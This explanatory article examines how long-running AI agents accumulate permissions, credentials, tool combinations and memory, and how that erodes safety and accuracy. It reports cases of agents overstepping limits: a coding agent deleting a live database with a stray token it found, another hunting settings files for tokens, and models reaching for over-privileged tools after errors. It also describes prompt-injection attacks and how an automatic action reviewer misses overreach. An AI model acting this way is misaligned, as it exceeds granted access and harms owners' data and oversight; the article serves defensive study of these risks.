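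Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This matters when software turns past approvals into future permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy, partly from their earlier decisions. Their 205 participants were answering a study about their preferences, but the same method trained on a tired user's clicks could learn to approve things the user never read. Those learned permissions could also be hard to correct. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that adjust permissions to a user's choices without letting the user prevent or reverse the adjustment.

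People are more cautious when they set rules before the work begins. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Claude Code users often write their rules after many prompts have interrupted them, which may help explain why so many of those rules are broad, although these users also differ from the study's participants in other ways.

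Choosing "ask" did not protect people much. Everyone in the study supervised 18 agent actions in a simulated day, and seven of these went beyond what the user had requested. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven than people who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

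### Credentials that outlast their purpose

The quickest way to give an agent access is often to reuse an existing credential. Suppose a company has a script that produces a sales report every night. The script uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and this one can read the whole customer database. When an agent takes over the report, it inherits the account. The extra access made little difference when the script only ever ran one query, but the agent can run any query the account permits.

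Software accounts often have much more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed, and one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of their permissions. These figures describe ordinary software, but an agent that takes over such an account gets the same permissions.

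Agents also use people's credentials. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with its user's token and gains about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. It can use them in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. The user can issue a new token each time or issue one broad token and not have to revisit it.

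Some services let people create tokens that work until someone revokes them. Once such a token is in a settings file, nothing prompts its owner to look at it again. An agent that reads the file in September can use a token someone made for a single job in March.

Access granted for a trial can last in much the same way. A team testing an agent may give it wide access to find out what it can do, and plan to narrow it later. If the trial goes well, people start to depend on the agent, and removing access might break something. If it goes badly, they stop using the agent and forget what it can still access.

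The product can also make access hard to revoke. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had access when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were uninstalling the app or using the operating system's controls, where available. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did.

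An agent can also outlast the employee who set it up. If it uses that employee's account and the company closes the account, the agent stops working, and someone has to reconnect it, perhaps in a hurry and with a broader account. If the company leaves the account open to keep the agent running, it keeps a former employee's access. Giving the agent its own account avoids both problems, but the person who knew why it needed each permission has still left. Figures on how often agents keep access from a trial or from a departed employee are hard to find. The best reason to expect that both happen is that staff accounts accumulate leftover permissions in similar ways.

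### The Railway deletion

A leftover token led to the loss of a live database in April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24 and identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The database belonged to PocketOS, a company whose customers include car-rental businesses. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is separate from the live system.

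PocketOS hosted its database with a company called Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted the live database. The agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to ask Railway's API to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had told it to delete a database. According to Abdelwahab, it took the deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. If a person had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered all the data.

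Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project, which the user can narrow to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Its founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything else. Both companies had reasons to shift the blame, but they agree that the token was far too powerful for its job. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to excessive access.

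A review of the agent's permissions could easily have missed this token, because nobody had deliberately given it to the agent. The token was for another job and was in a file unrelated to the agent's task. A list of an agent's permissions therefore has to include every credential the agent can find and use, even those its owner never meant to give it. This could have happened with a short-lived agent too, since the token was already on the machine, but an agent that works on one machine for months may gain access to more and more such files.

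Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to log in to a system and began searching settings files for other access tokens to try. The case is adapted from the company's internal incident log.

Railway responded by making deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). This protects against the same mistake, whoever makes it, but it does not limit what else can be done with the account-wide tokens that customers may still have on their machines.

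### What the usage figures leave out

A researcher would need to follow the same agents for months to find out how standing permissions grow. Anthropic's figures come closest, but they track users instead of agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approvals (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic sees this gradual rise as a sign of growing trust.

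Part of the rise may come from differences between heavy users and others. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Manual approval was also the default then, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Full auto-approval in one session also doesn't show which permissions remain in the next.

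The August figures cover lasting rules, but they only count users who have at least one, so they don't show how many rules each user has or how often people delete them. Neither dataset records which tokens an agent can access. Both describe a coding product, so they provide little evidence about an office assistant that reads mail.

To fill this gap, researchers would need a monthly record of the same agents' rules, credentials and connected systems, and a log of which ones each agent used. They could then measure how many permissions arrive each month and what fraction of the unneeded ones people remove. These two quantities determine how far privilege creep goes in a staff account. Until someone publishes such a record, the evidence supports only the conclusion that many users of one popular agent have given it very broad standing rules, and that the share of users with rules of some kind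 was rising quickly in mid-2026.

### Whether oversight has changed form

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but in a different way. In the February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work it does before it stops or someone stops it. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns. Someone who lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may well oversee it better than someone who repeatedly approves its actions without reading them.

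The reasons people gave for interrupting make this less reassuring. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruption also requires someone to be watching, which is unlikely when an agent sorts mail overnight.

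Anthropic also uses software to review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks any action that the harness does not already allow as safe. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving these out makes the reviewing model less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or instructions hidden in a web page. A quick first check is designed to block too much rather than too little, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the first one blocked.

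In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. An automatic reviewer can therefore also apply an old approval to a new action that it doesn't cover.

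Anthropic compared the reviewer with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both.

The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so people at work might catch more. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and an 89% catch rate is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

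Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the reviewer is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He asks for more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

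The study by Yan offers some independent evidence and is less favourable to automatic review. A third group, which had a model review each action, blocked 14.5 points more overreach than the group with standing rules. People who approved every action individually did slightly better, blocking 20.1 points more than the standing-rules group. However, they had only 18 actions to judge, so they had little time to get tired, and they saw overreach far more often than most people would in a normal day. Together, the two studies suggest that people can review a short list of actions reasonably well, but that an automatic reviewer is better for long sessions.

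Auto mode also leaves standing permissions in place. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as the Python rule, but keeps them in the settings file. Narrow rules still apply. If the user later switches to manual mode for closer control over a delicate task, the Python rule applies again, and the agent can run Python commands without asking. The user may have written that rule six months earlier and forgotten it.

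Many unattended agents may not use auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but sessions launched by scripts and agents built with Anthropic's developer kit still started in manual mode. When such an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer permission prompts, so its owner has to decide in advance what to allow and has a strong incentive to allow enough that it never gets stuck.

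### Permissions that expire

Automatic review judges each action but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. Setting permissions to expire reduces how many the agent holds. In the simplest version, the agent receives a credential for one task and loses it when the task ends or a time limit passes. GitHub can already issue applications tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories. If PocketOS's token had expired after a day, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

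"Elastic least privilege", the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, adds prices to this idea. The agent permanently holds a small set of permissions, called its baseline. It can borrow others for a limited time, within limits its owner sets in advance. More powerful permissions have shorter leases:

longest lease = 60 minutes ÷ power

The paper suggests a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which gives leases of 60 minutes, 20 minutes and just under 7 minutes. Each borrowed permission also uses up a budget that refills over time:

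cost per minute = s × sum of (h × power) over all borrowed permissions

Here h rises when the agent makes repeated requests, and s rises as the agent gets closer to holding a combination of permissions that the organisation forbids. When the budget runs out, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses, so it can choose a way to do the task that uses less, or return a permission early.

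In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a failing build. If it borrows read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, s is 3 and the cost is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. If it instead reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both, it spends 93 units. The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on working agents. They acknowledge that an agent might ignore the prices or spend too little to finish the task. A separate program enforces the time limits and the budget, so they would apply in either case.

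That program can only control credentials it issued. An agent that finds an old token in a file, as in the Railway case, bypasses it. Short leases also do little against harm that happens quickly, and a single request was enough to delete PocketOS's database. The paper therefore recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

Expiring permissions occasionally stall overnight jobs. If a person has to renew each permission, the renewals also interrupt them and become more prompts to approve without reading. Automatic renewal avoids the interruptions, but a permission that always renews itself is a standing permission in practice. Staff have little reason to renew access they no longer use, but software can request everything again without effort, so renewal should depend on whether the agent has recently used the permission.

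Permissions can build up even when renewal depends on use. Under elastic least privilege, the owner gets a suggestion to add a permission to the agent's baseline once the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks. This saves repeated requests, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to excessive access. Suppose an owner adds every permission that the agent needs in at least half of its tasks, and ten permissions are each needed in exactly half. The average task then needs five of the ten, but the agent holds all ten during every task.

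The proposal also flags baseline permissions that the agent has stopped using, but it would flag none of these ten because the agent uses them all regularly. According to the paper, regular use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. An owner who is asked about an eleventh permission therefore needs to see the other ten and consider whether the agent could go back to borrowing some of them.

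## What tools and integrations make possible in combination

Giving an eleventh tool to an agent that has ten creates ten new pairs of tools, and a reviewer who looks only at the new tool examines none of them. A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four tools make 6 pairs and twenty make 190. Reviewing all 190 would mostly waste time, because most pairs, such as a calendar reader and a currency converter, are no more dangerous together than apart. It would also miss harm that takes three tools to cause, and twenty tools make 1,140 sets of three. A better approach is to work out which properties are dangerous together and check which of them each tool supplies.

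### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three properties that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The attack works because language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read, a weakness that Willison named prompt injection. For example, an attacker could email the agent a request to forward its owner's password-reset messages.

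Willison had collected dozens of examples by June 2025, in products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can fix only its own product. If a user connects one company's mail tool, another's file store and a third's web browser, each tool may be secure on its own, and no vendor is responsible for the combination. One tool can also supply all three properties. GitHub's connector for agents could read public issues, which anyone can write, and could also open private code and publish changes.

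Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third property because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a job needs all three properties, the agent's actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

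The rule makes a review manageable. A reviewer labels each tool A, B, C or some mixture, and the agent has every label that any of its tools has. For twenty tools, that means 60 yes-or-no answers. The office assistant from the earlier example would look like this:

| Month | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Incoming mail | The mailbox | None: a person sends each draft |
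| March | Also invitations from outsiders | Also the calendar and memory file | None, if calendar access is read-only |
| May | No change | Also the customer database | None, if database access is read-only |
| July | No change | No change | Sends mail unapproved |
| September | No change | Also finance files | Sends mail unapproved |

The mailbox supplies A and B from the start because it holds both strangers' messages and the company's own correspondence. Permission to send mail without approval completes the set in July. September's permission only lets the assistant read some files, but by then a stranger who emails the assistant may be able to get it to send anything it can read, including those files. If the March calendar access let the assistant invite outsiders to meetings, the set was already complete then, because an invitation can also carry data.

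Meta's example is also an email agent, and Meta gives three ways to bring it back to two properties. The owner can accept mail only from trusted senders, remove the agent's access to private data, or have a person check any message to an untrusted recipient. Either of the first two would stop the office assistant from doing its job, which is to answer strangers using customer records. That leaves human approval, but Yan's participants approved 133 overreaching actions. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that approval may not work for background processes, which include much of what a long-lived agent does.

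These protections also weaken in other ways the longer an agent runs. The rule counts properties within a session, so an agent could read the web in one session and handle private data in the next. If it has a memory file, that file can carry text from the first session into the second. Attackers also get more attempts. Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of injection attacks. Even at that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%.

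An agent that satisfies the rule can still do serious damage without an attacker. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only access to a sensitive system (B) and the ability to change it (C). Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so checking an agent against the three labels is only a minimum precaution.

### Combinations across several agents

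Suppose the office assistant saves a daily summary of complaints in a shared folder, and the company adds a second agent that reads the folder and issues refunds. The assistant can't issue refunds, and the refund agent never reads strangers' mail. But a stranger's email can now influence a refund through the summary, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a method for finding such chains. It arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between actions on two different resources is

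distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and F rises from 1 to 2 with sensitivity. With F at 1.75, the distance is about 0.22 for finance and engineering if they belong to the same division (D = 1), and 0.875 for finance and legal if they have only the company in common (D = 0).

The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads and the greatest distance between the first agent's writes and the second's reads is at least a threshold the company sets. It treats agents that can message each other as able to influence each other. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The company limits how far apart these actions may be and must authorise every arrow.

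The method also looks for three patterns that Parisel calls collusion, although the agents need not intend anything:

- An agent that can approve access also influences the agent that would use it.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it.
- A chain of influence connects areas that the company means to keep separate.

Parisel applies the method to ten invented agents. In one pair, the first agent wants access to a release, and the second decides on that release after reviewing evidence the first agent wrote. The method flags this pair because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request, even though each agent stays within its individual limit. It flags one other pair, whose agents also stay within their individual limits.

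Parisel designed the example to produce these cases, so it can't show how common they are. The result is also fragile, because the largest distance in both flagged pairs, 0.21875, equals the threshold, and raising the threshold to 0.22 would remove both findings. The distance measure ignores what an action does, so reading a record and deleting it are zero apart. The method also needs an accurate map of which agent can read and write what, and the organisations in the older studies often lacked such a map even for their staff. A reviewer can still use the central idea without the formulas by asking who reads what an agent writes and what those readers can do.

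### How memory changes the use of a tool

A new tool also combines with every note already in the agent's memory. Dabas and colleagues showed in experiments that irrelevant memories of a user's temperament can worsen tool calls, measuring the share of critical settings that changed for the worse. In one scenario, the agent has a note that its user skims novels, and it has to merge a large set of product data. It should choose "comprehensive" checking however the user likes to read. A reviewer would have no reason to object to either the note or the merging tool on its own.

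The team wrote the original memories with the tools in view, so a memory might contain the word "quick" when "quick" was also the bad setting. To remove this overlap, they moved each set of memories to a different scenario that shared none of its wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. This version is closer to ordinary use, where notes are written without future tools in mind. A small share of biased memories produced nearly the full effect.

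Memory software can make the problem worse. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often saved a preference without its personal context, so a remark about novels could become a general instruction to be quick.

To find out whether real tools have settings like these, the researchers scanned 6,062 tools on 288 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their scanner flagged 608, or 10%. They then tried to produce the effect with GPT-5.2 on copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case the model made a new GitLab code project public instead of private, which would have exposed code covered by US health-privacy law.

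If those samples are typical, about 840 of the 6,062 tools are susceptible, and the scanner missed nearly two in five of them. The miss rate is rough because it depends on three tools. "Susceptible" means only that researchers could find memories, tailored to each tool, that caused the effect.

The researchers looked for a cause in Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activity they could inspect. The memories shifted that activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be hasty, thrifty or careless. When the researchers counteracted the shift, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls it had previously gotten wrong. This suggests that the model treats a personal preference much like an instruction about the task.

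The defences helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered the rate at which it worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the memories were neutral. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where personal memories and professional tasks are unrelated. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. An owner could also have the harness lock the most important settings, for instance by keeping every new project private unless a person chooses otherwise. This would work regardless of what is in memory, but only for settings someone has thought to protect.

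### Powerful tools as a fallback

An unneeded tool may go unused for months until the usual tool fails. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do then, and whether privilege labels help them choose better. They ran eight models through 544 simulated tasks from an existing benchmark. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. Each ordinary tool failed the first time with a temporary error and worked if the agent tried it again.

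The models chose powerful tools mostly in response to these failures. When every tool worked on the first try, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. When tools failed, they turned to a powerful one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. A test without tool failures would therefore miss most of this behaviour.

The researchers then added labels to the tool descriptions for each tool's privilege type and its cost from 1 to 10. In another condition, they told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of the five larger models used a powerful tool at least once.

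| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The labels look more effective than this on the benchmark's usual measure, which counts only cases in which an agent takes a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Labels halved Qwen3.5's rate of such cases, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but in many tasks the model still took the powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once. With labels and instruction, Qwen3.5 completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

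Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many owners would prefer an error report to a direct edit of the employee database, even though stopping would leave an overnight job unfinished.

Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but cannot replace it. A model can ignore a label, and someone who can edit the label can mislead the model. The labels they tested were also unusually good, since the costs they assigned separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones in every task. Even so, Qwen3.5 with both kinds of help still used a powerful tool in more than a third of tasks. If an agent never needs such a tool, the owner can remove it.

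### Integrations that change after approval

An owner approves an integration once, but another company usually keeps running and changing it. With MCP, for example, the agent gets each tool's description from the provider's server, so the provider can reword it without the owner doing anything.

Even an irrelevant detail in a tool description can change how an agent uses its tools. As a control, Parkinson's team added a typical response time to each description, with a sentence explaining the figure. This raised DeepSeek's premature use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because DeepSeek less often gave up without calling any tool. One other model showed a smaller but clear increase, and the changes in the remaining six could have been due to chance.

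A provider can also change when its tools ask for approval. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that its agents would ask for confirmation before eight more standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce did this to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and it probably made the agents safer. But a company whose agent had been cancelling orders unattended would have to find someone to confirm the cancellations.

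The companies behind an integration can change too. In 2024, Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought a chat agent called Drift (the name is a coincidence). Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* lists three outside companies added between February and May 2026 to process data for services including Drift. Salesloft announced each addition publicly, but a customer who had approved Drift earlier would still have to notice the announcement and decide whether the approval covered the new company.

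### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Businesses put Drift's chat agent on their websites and connected it to systems such as Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. Between August 8 and August 18, 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

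According to Clari/Salesloft, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. The attacker did not have to trick the chat agent or break into Salesforce. The customers could have tested the chat agent's behaviour thoroughly and learned nothing about this risk, which came from the agent's permissions and where its provider stored them.

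The theft also shows how one connection can lead to others. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services. A company that listed Drift's access as "customer records" would have missed any system whose password someone had pasted into a support case. The attacker also used tokens for a separate email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts.

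Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens on August 20. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security firm as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but a Drift token could still open the firm's Salesforce data. SpyCloud ended that access only after it learned of the incident. It is unknown how many other former customers were in the same position.

A similar theft in 2026 involved an AI office product that its maker, Context, was shutting down. According to Context's *Security Update*, an intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a software company. Vercel was not a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had apparently signed up with a work account, so the connection would not have appeared on a list of products Vercel had bought.

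Some credentials can keep working after a customer cancels a subscription or a vendor shuts down a product. After the Drift theft, Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected other systems with API keys they managed themselves. Clari/Salesloft told those customers to revoke the keys in each connected system, which they could do only if they remembered the connections.

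## How a growing memory can make an agent less accurate

An agent's answers can get worse as its memory grows, even if nobody changes its permissions or connections. By October the office assistant has seven months of notes. It may know more than it did in March, but it has more entries to search, more of them are out of date, and it may have rewritten its summaries many times. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decline with a set of tests called AgingBench.

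### The memory pipeline

Information passes through four stages between a conversation and a later answer. Suppose a customer, Harlow Ltd, emails in March to ask that its invoices go to its Leeds office.

1. Write: the software turns the email into something it can keep, such as a note, a line in a summary or an exact copy.
2. Store: the entry stays in memory, where later maintenance can change or delete it.
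3. Retrieve: when someone asks the assistant to invoice Harlow, the software searches for relevant entries and shows them to the model.
4. Use: the model works out what to do from those entries.

Some systems skip retrieval and put the whole memory in the prompt. A mistake at any stage of handling memory can have the same result, such as an invoice sent to the wrong address. Writing to memory is especially hard because the software must decide what to keep before anyone knows what the assistant will need.

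AgingBench distinguishes four kinds of decline:

- Compression: details disappear when the software summarises or rewrites the memory. The note about Leeds becomes "Harlow has special invoicing arrangements".
- Interference: the right entry is still there, but similar ones crowd it out. By September the assistant has invoice addresses for 40 customers, and its search brings up the wrong one.
- Revision: Harlow moves to York in July, but the assistant keeps using the Leeds address. It may also be unable to say how often Harlow has moved, because no single note contains the answer.
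- Maintenance: the company replaces the model in October, and the new model drops Harlow's address when it next rewrites the notes.

### How AgingBench works

Zhu's team generated conversation histories for six kinds of assistant, covering research, daily life, project decisions, software, personal notes, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email. The main histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Some tests use 200 sessions.

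In the first eight sessions, the simulated user mentions facts such as a library membership number. Later sessions include 12 similar details for each fact, such as other people's membership numbers. Other values, such as where the user works, change repeatedly. At up to ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions using what its memory contains at that point. A program compares each reply with the known answer, so the scores do not depend on an AI judge. A strong model that could read the full histories answered 99% of the questions correctly, which shows that almost all of them can be answered from the histories.

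The team tested ten memory systems with several models, usually on 18 histories for each combination. The current version of the paper uses a different setup from the first version (May 2026), so their figures do not match.

The table gives results for five of the systems. In each cell, the first number is for GPT-4o mini and the second is for the newer GPT-6 Luna. All the numbers are shares between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

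| Memory system | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed values answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable copy of every exchange | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 0.88, 0.56 | 0.15, 0.21 | 0.56, 0.13 |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.04 |
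| Notebook that the model edits | 0.76, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.06 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts short entries | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.09 |

### What the memories lost

The rewritten summaries lost most of the facts, partly because the researchers limited them to 2% of the length of the history, or roughly 1,800 words after 50 sessions. In one history, the user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand. As GPT-6 Luna rewrote the summary, the line about the brand moved from the middle to near the end. The next few rewrites were too long, so the software cut off the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. A higher limit might have saved it, although a summary that grows with the history eventually becomes too long for the prompt.

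The notebook lost the same fact in a different way. GPT-4o mini first recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand as a store, then deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five. When later asked for the user's favourite brand, it named one that the user's roommate liked.

Answers drawn from the searchable copy got worse even though the copy lost nothing. With GPT-6 Luna, accuracy on the planted facts fell from about 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. The search often returned passages about other people. GPT-4o mini rarely indicated that it lacked the answer and increasingly gave someone else's value. The test's instruction to give only a name or a number encouraged this, so agents in ordinary use might indicate uncertainty more often.

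Accuracy also fell when a value had changed many times. In the 200-session histories, GPT-6 Luna with the searchable copy gave the current value 97% of the time when there had been six versions, but only 32% of the time when there had been 30. When the model could read the whole history, it still gave the current value 83% of the time with 30 versions. But it correctly said how many versions there had been only 6% of the time, down from 92% with six versions.

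Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDerive*, found a similar weakness on questions whose answers depend on several past events. All four memory systems they tested did worse than a simple keyword search, even though the same model scored 96% when given the relevant events. The systems also rarely inferred changes that no record stated directly. For instance, if the office assistant reads that a courier has gone out of business, it should stop treating that courier as Harlow's usual carrier.

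### What happens when the model changes

To measure losses from maintenance, Zhu and colleagues switched the model that writes the memory at session 30 but kept the one that answers questions. They compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the switch. Searchable copies did not change and stores of extracted entries barely did, but memories that a model keeps rewriting could change a lot.

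The largest loss came when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps the latest session and a summary of earlier ones. By session 50, the replacement had caused the memory to lose an extra 64% of the facts it held at session 8. Haiku 5.5 also lost more when each model ran this system from the start, with 88% of facts lost compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. But in the notebook system, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna prevented the loss of 21% of the facts. The outcome depends on how well the new model maintains that kind of memory, and the model's general ability does not reliably predict this.

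### Finding the stage that failed

An owner who knows only that the assistant gave Harlow's old address can't tell whether to improve the notes, the search or the model. AgingBench narrows down the cause by replacing one stage at a time with a perfect version.

The agent first answers the questions normally. It then answers them again with perfect retrieval, which hands it every relevant entry from its own memory. Finally, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, which makes writing perfect as well. In both tests the agent also sees the competing values, such as other customers' addresses, and has to choose between them. The errors are then

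retrieval error = accuracy with perfect retrieval − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with original passages − accuracy with perfect retrieval

use error = 1 − accuracy with original passages

Suppose the office assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. With perfect retrieval it answers 75 correctly, so 15 of its 40 errors come from retrieval. When given the original passages instead of its notes, it answers 95 correctly, so another 20 errors come from writing, because the notes had lost information it needed. The last five come from use, since the assistant had the information and still answered incorrectly. The owner should start by improving how the assistant writes its notes, which causes the most errors. A model that was better only at reading the notes would fix at most five.

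In AgingBench, for example, GPT-6 Luna answered 62% of fact questions correctly at session 50 when using the searchable copy, with a use error of about 2%. The copy stores the original passages, so there is no writing error, and retrieval errors account for the remaining 36 points or so. The last figure is approximate because the paper reports accuracy and use error separately, perhaps for different sets of questions.

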